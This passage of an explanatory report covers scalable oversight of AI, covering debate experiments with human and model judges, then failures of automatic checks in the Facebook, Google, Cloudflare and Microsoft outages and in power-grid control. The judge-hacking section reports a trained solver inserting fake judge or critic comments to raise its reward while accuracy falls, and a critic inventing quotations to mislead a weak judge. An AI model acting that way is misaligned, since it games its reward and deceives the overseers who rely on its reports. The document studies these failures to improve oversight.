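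Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of people who had read the same debate, forming 72 groups of three and giving more weight to the votes of confident members. The groups' answers were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussion did not help the group of 127, whose accuracy stayed at about 62% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An overseer with three judges should therefore collect their verdicts separately.

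### Models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. The results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and three other commercial models didn't change significantly. All three small open models did worse, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

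The order of the arguments had a large effect on some of the small models. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 27.3% when it came second. The researchers could detect this because they showed every debate in both orders. An overseer who uses a model as a judge should do the same and distrust any verdict that changes with the order.

Most of the commercial models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, which left debate little room to help. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief. After reading the debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. However, the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough, so the scores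 may partly reflect how each model handled that conflict.

### Debate as a source of training labels

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate improves the accuracy of a judge's verdicts, which can then be used to train a model. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the problem and the answer.

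In the consultancy condition, the same model defended its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than assigning sides at random, which can make a model defend an answer it would not have given. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves every answer scores badly.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
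|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt. These gains came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong answers.

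Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less of the work once they had a critic's opinion. If a challenger objects that action 6,214 deletes every region, for example, a judge who opens that entry is more useful than one who only notes the objection.

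The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Their later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), adds a mathematics task and instead describes debate as helping once the judge is above a certain level of capability. Both explanations suggest a test an overseer could run before relying on debate. She could give the critic and the judge finished jobs with known faults, then check whether the critic finds more of them than the judge does and whether the judge opens the entries the critic names.

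Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' accuracy. One independent critique provided most of the benefit with fewer resources. These results may not hold for the halving procedure, which depends on several turns.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

In an ordinary debate, each model defends its answer to the end, even if its opponent has shown that the answer is wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the models concede in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that disagree look for the claim their disagreement depends on, and after each exchange either can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

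The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two advising models answered correctly. The advisers were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and the judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments, with no discussion | 57.0% |
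| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, advisers and judges, and the difference was significant in 8 of them. But on average, disagreement resolution did slightly worse than taking the first answer from Claude Sonnet 4 or Kimi K2, which were the stronger advisers on all three sets of questions. Debate did worse than showing the judge two arguments written independently.

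The judge also contributed very little. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both advisers agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost always accepted it.

This probably explains why the method suited weak judges best. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the only pair of advisers used in this test, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate. Two groups of stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with it, perhaps because they could learn something from an unresolved argument.

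Agreement between two models carries another risk for an audit. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and models often make the same mistakes. If a defender and a challenger both conclude that a link to a customer file was harmless, the head of operations can't use a remaining dispute to decide where to look. She could reduce the risk by reading their original answers as well as the agreed one.

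### A wider gap between overseer and overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how the gap in ability affects oversight in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had models play four games, including debate and one about hidden backdoors in code, and measured the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If a game favours neither side, the weaker player's expected chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)), which is 36% for a gap of 100 points, 24% for 200 and 9% for 400.

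An oversight game can favour one side, so these percentages illustrate the scale and aren't estimates of how often oversight works. Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which each model helps supervise a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate succeeded more often than the other three games at the same gap, but success in all four fell as the overseen model became stronger. A debate method that works with today's models therefore needs testing again as models get better at debating.

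### Judge hacking

In the three experiments from 2026 described so far, nobody trained the models to persuade their judges. Such training makes the judge's task harder, because the model learns whatever convinces the judge. *Judge hacking* means winning by exploiting the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was right, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

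Without a critic, the solver soon learned to hack the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began adding comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

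The researchers then added a critic that earned more when the solver earned less, training the same model to play both roles. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. Stable accuracy is probably more useful than the extra two points, since someone without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

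But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference. It often conceded early in training but rarely later.

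The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its assessments to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver was allowed to reply, accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players. They describe a similar experiment by another group in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. So the amount of hacking depends on details such as word limits, the number of turns and the strength of the judge. None of these studies measured how far a model trained this way could mislead a human judge.

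An audit has one advantage over mathematics here, because software can compare every quotation in a debate with the execution record and reject any that doesn't match. This would stop invented quotations, but not a long and misleading argument built from real ones.

### From test questions to execution records

None of these experiments had people judge a debate about what agents had done. The code experiment by Elasky and colleagues comes closest, but its judges were models and its programs were answers to short competition problems. Kenton and colleagues mention records of coding agents' work as a case that needs methods like debate, but they tested only mathematics.

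The old experiments with hidden stories may be more relevant to the head of operations than they first appear. Jiang and colleagues call the hidden text an artificial barrier, because it gives the debaters more information than the judges, not greater ability. In her audit the barrier is real, because she can't read 10,000 entries, just as the judges couldn't read the story. She relies on two models that have read everything and can quote passages she can trust. Debate is useful to her even if it only points her to the right entry.

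The stories were about 5,000 to 8,000 words long, though, much shorter than an execution record, and the researchers had an answer to every question. An auditor may have no answer key, for instance when she decides whether exposing the customer file broke the command. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to recognise in tasks like this than in mathematics.

Faults are also much rarer in an audit than in most experiments. In the study by Carro and colleagues, half the statements were false. Suppose that one job in 50 has a serious fault, and that a judge is right 90% of the time on both faulty and sound jobs. Out of 1,000 jobs, she would catch 18 of the 20 faulty ones but also reject 98 sound ones, so about 84% of her rejections would be false alarms. She could quickly dismiss many of these if the challenger had to name a particular entry, but not if it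 claimed only that there was a fault somewhere.

A more direct test would be to plant faults in some execution records, as contractors in the CriticGPT study planted bugs in code, and have people judge debates about the records. Most of the records would need to have no planted faults, so that the test also measures how often a challenger trained to win persuades people to reject sound work.

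## The automatic check that failed in Facebook's 2021 outage

Debate and AI critics both take up a person's time, but some commands take effect too quickly for a person to review them. A change to the settings of a worldwide computer network can reach every machine in a few seconds, while the head of operations needs 30 seconds to read one entry in her record. Network engineers therefore rely on an *automatic check*, a program that approves or blocks a command before it takes effect. On 4 October 2021, one of these checks failed at Facebook. Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline around the world from shortly before noon until the evening, US Eastern time.

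### One maintenance command

Facebook published its account of the outage the next day. The company stores its data and runs its apps in large data centres, and smaller facilities pass users' requests on to them. A private network, the *backbone*, connects all these buildings with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Engineers often take part of it offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update the software on a router, a machine that directs traffic.

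During one of these jobs, a command meant to assess how much backbone capacity was available instead took down every connection in the backbone and cut the data centres off from the internet. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands to stop mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

A second failure followed automatically. The smaller facilities also run servers for the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. Other networks find those servers through route announcements, which networks exchange using the border gateway protocol. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw their announcements whenever they can't reach the data centres. This makes sense when one facility has a bad connection, because requests can go to another. But on 4 October every facility lost its connection at once, so all the DNS servers withdrew their announcements.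 They still worked, but other networks could no longer find them.

Much of the engineers' own equipment depended on the network they had to repair. They couldn't reach the data centres in the normal way, and many of their tools for investigating outages needed DNS. Their out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies, was down too. They had to send people to the buildings, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. The routers are also hard to modify, even with physical access. Facebook still considers the extra security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

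The engineers couldn't switch everything back on at once either. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. They restored the load gradually, using their experience from "storm" drills. In these drills they deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never practised losing the entire backbone.

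### A broken check looks like a working one

Facebook mentions no human check between the command and its effects, only the audit tool. Its account doesn't make clear whether a person or a program issued the command, although *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* in Communications of the ACM attributes it to the system that manages backbone capacity.

The tool's failure produced no warning, because a dangerous command missed by a broken tool runs just as a safe command approved by a working one does. Even if the tool had approved 10,000 harmless commands before that day, its perfect record would not have shown whether it could block a harmful one. To find that out, engineers have to give the tool commands it should block, on a simulated network, much as researchers planted bugs to test CriticGPT.

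Fred Cohen, a security researcher, told Communications of the ACM that "no single act should have this level of consequence" and called Facebook negligent. He was right that a tool that may have bugs needs another safeguard. Negligence is harder to judge from outside, because Facebook declined to say more about the tool. The tool may have examined the wording of commands, predicted their effects or done something else.

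### Defences against a command that reaches everything

A program can simulate a command's effect on the network before engineers run it, and block the command if, for example, a data centre would lose its last connection. But the simulation can miss problems that involve anything its model of the network leaves out. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes a more realistic test for the Microsoft service of that name, which directs internet traffic to customers' applications. Each server runs an extra process, called Food Taster, that handles no customer traffic and loads every new configuration first. If the configuration crashes Food Taster, the processes that serve customers never load it.

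In a *staged release*, engineers apply a change to a small group of machines or customers first, then wait to see its effects before extending it. Software can also monitor health measures, such as the share of requests that fail, and stop or reverse the release when they get worse.

Suppose a company with 10,000 servers sends a faulty setting to 100 of them. It extends the release to 1,000 servers after 15 minutes, to 5,000 after 30 and to all 10,000 after 45. Once the first server fails, people need ten minutes to identify the change responsible and stop the release, while a monitoring program needs one minute.

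| Time before the fault appears | Servers reached when people stop the release | Servers reached when a program stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 100 | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 100 |
| 25 minutes | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Without stages, every figure in the table would be 10,000. If repairs take 40 minutes, the fault in the first row loses 4,000 server-minutes of service instead of 400,000. The stages also give people time to act, since ten minutes of thought is fast enough when the next group is still 13 minutes away. The fault stays within the first group only if the wait is longer than the fault's delay plus the reaction time. The last row shows what happens if a fault takes longer to appear than the whole release takes.

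A small first group can also miss a rare problem. If one customer in 1,000 uses the feature that triggers a fault, a first group of 100 customers has about a 90% chance of including no one who uses it.

Another defence is to limit how much a single command can affect. The retailer's agents worked one region at a time, in a staged release, but the entry "all" in action 6,214 skipped the stages. If the deleting agent's account had had access to only the northern region, the database would have blocked most of the deletion.

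Finally, engineers need a way in that doesn't depend on the system they are repairing. Facebook's emergency network was supposed to provide one.

### Google staged the code but not the data

By 2025, after Facebook's widely publicized outage, the large network companies were releasing new software in stages. But two outages that year showed that they didn't always do the same for the settings and data that the software reads.

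The first outage began at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report for Ventrata's customers. The report concerns Service Control, a program that is itself an automatic check. It decides whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control and released the new code region by region. Nothing went wrong during the release because the faulty part of the code ran only when it met a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet.

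Two weeks later, someone added a policy with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. The staged release had not tested the code that failed. Google says a *feature flag*, a switch that turns on a new feature gradually, would have exposed the fault in testing.

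Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The new feature had an emergency off switch, but it took about 25 minutes to get the switch ready and 40 to finish applying it everywhere. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read from, and one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first report. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

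Facebook's check failed *open*, meaning it let a bad command through, while Google's failed *closed*, meaning it blocked legitimate requests. Google promised to make Service Control fail open in future. That suits a quota check, where the worst result is that some customers use more than their share for an hour, but it would be a bad rule for a tool that protects the backbone. Neither rule would have helped Facebook if the bug made its tool approve the command, because a wrong approval doesn't register as a failure.

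### Cloudflare's file of duplicates

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One part of it, Bot Management, scores each request for signs that a program sent it (Cloudflare, 2025). The scoring model reads a file of *features*, the traits it uses to tell people from bots. Because attackers change their methods quickly, a database query generates a new file every five minutes, and the network distributes it to every machine.

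On 18 November 2025, engineers changed who could see certain tables in the database. The query then listed many features twice, and the file doubled in size. The software on Cloudflare's machines had room for 200 features, far above the roughly 60 in normal use, and checked the file against that limit. When the file exceeded it, the software crashed and stopped serving traffic instead of rejecting the file.

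The engineers had been changing the database one part at a time. This did not limit the damage, because the file went everywhere at once, and the gradual change made the fault harder to find. Each file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had answered the query, so the whole network kept failing and recovering. The engineers suspected an attack, and some became more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

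In Cloudflare's timeline, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors. It took until 14:24 to stop the bad files, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The automatic alarm saved little time because the engineers still had to find which change was responsible. Engineers at Google took ten minutes to do the same.

Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, Cloudflare failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications behind its network. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that a fix to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole caused errors in an internal testing tool. The team turned the tool off with a global kill switch, and that change set off the outage. An emergency stop that acts everywhere at once is also a command carried out by many systems, so it needs checking like any other.

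Cloudflare admits in *Code Orange* (2025) that it released software through a series of gates, starting with its own employees, but sent out configuration changes instantly, which it says is rarely necessary. Security controls and tools that depended on one another had also slowed the repairs, as they had at Facebook four years earlier.

### Faults that passed every stage

Microsoft was already rolling out its customers' configuration changes in stages when it had two outages in October 2025. The first, on 9 October, mainly affected Europe and Africa. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the protection system had correctly blocked a bad configuration, but engineers then cleaned up the stuck data by hand in a way that bypassed the protection, and the bad configuration spread.

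On 29 October, servers loaded a bad configuration and appeared healthy, so the release passed every check and went worldwide. The fault showed up later, as in the last row of the table, when the servers cleared old configurations from memory and crashed. By then the system had saved the bad configuration as its "last known good" copy, the one it would use to undo a failed release. Reloading everything from scratch took about four and a half hours.

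Microsoft first said, in a statement quoted by The Stack, that a software defect had let the change bypass the safety checks. According to the later, more detailed account, the change went through the checks and passed. The first explanation calls for closing the bypass, while the second calls for checks that wait longer or test something else, so that they catch a delayed fault.

### What the companies changed

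Facebook promised better testing and drills, including ways to simulate the loss of its backbone. Cloudflare has published much more about its own fixes, and its *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that they were complete. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes in stages, monitors the network's health and reverses changes that cause trouble. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes reach the free customers first. Cloudflare also built backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April.

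Cloudflare says the change that caused the November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That seems plausible, since the fault appeared as soon as a machine loaded the file. But this is the company's own assessment, and it says only that "in most cases" configuration changes no longer go out instantly.

Microsoft made its servers finish loading a configuration before reporting success, so that a fault of this kind appears within ten seconds. It also removed ways to bypass its protection system and added stages with longer waits. Changes that used to reach every site in five to ten minutes then took about 45 minutes, though Microsoft planned to shorten that time once Food Taster was running.

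Google promised in June 2025 to roll out globally copied data gradually and to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags, but its progress looks uneven. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change to a safety filter shared by all Gemini models caused errors for almost two hours. Google then promised mandatory validation checkpoints for such releases, which suggests that this service had not required them before.

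In an incident from the same log, an automatic check also kept people from stepping in. On 20 October 2026, a Google data centre in London lost power from its only active supply line. The second line was switched off for repairs, but its cable was still live up to the open switch, where the control system measured the voltage. The system therefore registered power as available and didn't start the generators. A backup controller ran identical logic and failed in the same way. When staff tried to move the building to another supply remotely, the system blocked them because of the same reading, and the batteries ran out before they could move it another way. Google has since corrected the logic, and staff now practise the emergency procedure twice a shift, including starting the generators by hand.

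## How a few operators oversee a power grid

The generators in London stayed off because a control system treated one voltage reading as proof that the building had power. Power grid operators rely on readings from hundreds of thousands of places, nearly all of which they cannot see. Engineers have had a way to check such readings against one another since 1968.

### Twenty desks for 65 million people

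PJM runs the high-voltage grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 US states. According to PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2024), its operators manage the flow of power for 65 million people over 85,000 miles of lines. About 1,400 generators feed the network. When the US broadcaster VOA visited some years ago, PJM had two control rooms with 10 desks each and staffed both around the clock. That suggests about 20 operators at a time, although some desks may have been empty or shared. The power companies that PJM's operators direct also have their own control rooms, so more than 20 people are watching the grid.

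The standing command is to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any part of the grid. Software turns it into instructions for each power plant. According to PJM's *Markets & Operations*, the company tests the grid's condition all day, using data collected every four seconds from hundreds of thousands of points. Even 200,000 points would produce more than four billion readings a day. Nobody could read them all, and many faults need a response before a person could read even one, so machines do the fastest work.

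| Typical time | What acts | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a second | Protective relays | Disconnect a faulty line or an endangered generator | Choose the settings in advance |
| A few seconds | Automatic generation control | Adjusts power plants to keep supply equal to demand | Watch for problems |
| About five minutes | Dispatch software | Finds the cheapest mix of plants that overloads no line | Handle exceptions |
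| Hours or days | Operators and planners | Schedule plants, repairs and reserves | Make the decisions, with forecasts and simulations |

When a tree touches a power line, a relay detects the surge of current and opens the switches at both ends. It may reconnect the line a moment later in case the fault has cleared. If the line stays off, the power it carried immediately shifts to other lines. Generation control and dispatch then correct any resulting imbalance. The operator has to judge whether the grid could now withstand another loss and, if not, what to change. People can't intervene while the relay acts, so they have to check its settings beforehand, as Baum and colleagues recommend for fast systems in general.

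### Checking the meters against one another

Meters can be wrong, readings can arrive late, and some places have no meter. *State estimation* calculates the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings. This condition, or "state", is the voltage at every junction, including its timing relative to the others. These voltages and a model of the network together determine every flow of power. Zhu (2013) explains in *Power system state estimation* that the method needs more readings than unknowns. Physical laws relate the readings to one another, so each one helps to check the others.

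Chen (2015), in *Weighted-Least-Square(WLS) State Estimation*, sets out the usual form of the calculation. The program looks for the state *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

J(*x*) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(*x*))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the reading of meter *i*, hᵢ(*x*) is what that meter should show if the grid is in state *x*, and σᵢ is the typical size of the meter's error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight, so a meter with half the typical error of another counts four times as much.

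Suppose a meter shows 100 MW flowing into a junction, and meters on the two lines leaving it show 60 and 25 MW. Power that flows into a junction has to flow out, so 15 MW are missing. If the three meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 95 MW in and 65 and 30 MW out, which puts every reading 5 MW off. If the meters' standard error, σ, is 2 MW, then J, the sum of the squared differences divided by σ², is 3 × 5²/2², or 18.75. Working meters would produce a J above 3.84 only 5% of the time and one this high less than once in 50,000 times, so at least one reading is almost certainly bad.

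The program can't yet identify which one, because all three are equally far from the fit. Suppose a fourth meter at the far end of the second line shows 40 MW.

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Best fit (MW) | Difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the junction | 100 | 97 | +3 |
| First line out | 60 | 63 | −3 |
| Second line out, near end | 25 | 34 | −9 |
| Second line out, far end | 40 | 34 | +6 |

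The 25 MW reading now stands out. The program drops it and repeats the calculation, and the remaining three readings agree exactly.

This test finds only readings that disagree. Suppose 75 MW are leaving on the first line and 25 MW on the second, but the first line's meter shows 60 and both meters on the second line show 40. The four readings agree, so J is zero, although three of them are wrong. If the first line can safely carry only 70 MW, it is overloaded and the operator doesn't know.

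In general, errors pass the test if they change the readings exactly as a real change in the grid would. The method assumes that errors are independent, and independent errors rarely do this. An intruder who altered several meters could produce errors that pass. So could a fault that froze all the readings at their values from ten minutes ago, because those values were all correct at the same moment and so still agree with each other.

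A reading also passes if there is nothing to compare it with. If the junction had only the meter on the way in and the one on the first line, the program would calculate the second flow by subtraction, and an error in either reading would make the result wrong by the same amount. Zhu calls such readings critical measurements. He also points out that the method depends on the program knowing which lines are connected, and that the estimator stops working during large disturbances, when operators need it most.

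The head of operations could use the same idea in the database move. The number of records that left the old database should equal the number in the transfer files and the number that arrived. The check would be much stronger if separate systems produced the three counts than if the copying agent reported them all.

### Surviving the loss of any one part

Operators use state estimation to assess the grid's present condition. To check a plan, they use a rule called *N-1*, which requires the grid to keep working after the sudden loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Software removes one element at a time from a model of the grid and calculates whether the others stay within their limits.

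Suppose two identical lines supply a city and each can carry 100 MW. If each carries 60 MW, neither is overloaded, but the plan fails the test because the loss of one would put 120 MW on the other. Together they can safely supply only 100 MW. Three such lines could supply 200 MW.

The rule stops at one loss partly because the number of combinations grows quickly. In 2003, coordinators in eastern North America predicted flows using a model with 55,000 lines and transformers and more than 6,000 generators. Testing the loss of each element would take about 61,000 simulations, while testing every pair would take almost 1.9 billion. A grid that passes N-1 can therefore still fail if it loses two elements at once. After one loss, operators have to adjust the grid so that it could survive the next. To do that, they need to know about the first loss, and their software needs a good estimate of the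 grid's current state.

### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. The most detailed account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The blackout began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. A regional coordinator called MISO was also supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's part of the grid.

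| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | They saw no alarms |
| 14:27 | A line disconnected and reconnected | AEP, a neighbouring company, phoned at 14:32, and they dismissed the report |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main alarm server failed, then its backup | Automatic messages went only to IT staff |
| 15:05 | A tree put the first major line out of service | They saw no alarm |
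| 15:08 | IT staff restarted the main server, but the alarms stayed frozen | Nobody told them |
| 15:32 | A tree put a second line out of service | They saw no alarm |
| 15:41 | A tree put a third line out of service | AEP told them of a lost line |
| 15:42 | – | An operator told IT staff that the alarms weren't working |
| 16:05:57 | The loss of another line started a rapid collapse | – |

The rest of the control system mostly went on collecting valid readings. The operators could have found the lost lines by searching through their screens, but they had no reason to, because a screen without alarms normally means nothing is wrong. Facebook's engineers had the same problem with an audit tool that failed without warning. An alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's wasn't. If the software had sent a test alarm every minute, the operators could have noticed the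 failure by 14:16 instead of 15:42.

The backup server didn't help because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there, and that server failed 13 minutes later. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostics showed that every program was running, so the IT staff believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the control room whether alarms were coming in again.

Warnings reached the operators by phone. AEP called three times. A nuclear plant and FirstEnergy's own eastern control centre asked about lines that seemed to have failed, and MISO and PJM called about possible overloads. An overseer should want independent evidence like this, but the operators discounted the calls after comparing them with outdated information from their own source, which had stopped working.

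MISO's state estimator could have caught the problem, but it produced no result between the loss of the first line and 15:41, when the third line was already failing. It worked again after staff manually entered an outage on another line, Stuart-Atlanta, into its model. MISO's computers had received a signal from the first line's switches, but displayed it as a change in the switches, not as the loss of a line. MISO's operators learned of the loss that evening.

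AEP had noticed that the third line was in danger, and at 15:35 it asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in power transfers to relieve the line. Such cuts usually took 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, but the line failed six minutes after the request.

The three lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they touched trees that had grown too tall, so none was overloaded. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. N-1 covers one loss at a time, so it gives little protection when the same failure to trim trees threatens several lines on one hot afternoon.

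The operators had enough time to act, since an hour passed between the loss of the first line and the start of the rapid collapse, which broke up much of the northeastern grid in about six minutes. They had the authority, and under the industry's rules the duty, to change which plants were running or cut off some customers to save the rest, but they didn't know they needed to.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the organisation that sets North American reliability standards, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It blames decisions that people and organisations made, or failed to make, before that day. The alarm software's history supports this view. The software had failed before, and FirstEnergy had already decided to replace the whole system, but on 14 August the operators still had no alert to tell them when it stopped.

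### Twenty-two seconds in Spain

The operators in Spain and Portugal had far less time on 28 April 2025, when both countries lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and their final report came out on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls the blackout the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

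Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Spain had three main ways to absorb it. The first was large coils called shunt reactors, which operators had to connect manually. Conventional power plants were supposed to adjust how much they absorbed. Wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, as the rules then required. When a solar farm cut its output, it absorbed less, so the voltage rose.

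In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid swung up and down twice, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. These changes left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

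| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
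| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, shuts down |

The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first large disconnection, and another 22 seconds before the two countries lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid. ENTSO-E says there was no time to connect the remaining reactors by hand.

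The voltage had been fluctuating noticeably since 10:30, and ten minutes passed between the second swing and the final rise, so the operators might have acted earlier. But by 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, within the normal range. To see the danger, the operators needed to know how much more reactive power the grid could absorb and how quickly. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of this capacity could have prevented the collapse, and the panel recommends that operators be able to see the reserve in real time.

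### Local protection and a check that passed

Each plant's protective relays disconnect it when the voltage gets high enough to damage equipment. But every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. Facebook's DNS servers had responded similarly, each withdrawing for a reason that made sense locally.

Some relays also acted too early. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, states that the voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kV when overvoltage protection disconnected the transformer. The panel found that many plants' settings differed from the requirements, and some plants disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass.

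Even correct settings left little margin. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV at times, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin was at most 5 kV. It would have been at least 15 kV under the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe.

The grid had passed its N-1 checks that morning, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Another plant had filled in overnight for an Andalusian power plant that was out of service, and Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had concluded that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. N-1 checks test what happens when one element fails and the others respond as expected. They don't cover many plants reacting to the same rise in voltage, and a simulation that used the required relay settings would have missed the plants with different settings.

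The grid's emergency defences worked as designed, but they were built for a different problem. They automatically cut off customers when the grid's frequency drops because generation has fallen short of demand. The initial problem here was high voltage, and cutting off customers can raise voltage further by reducing the load on the lines.

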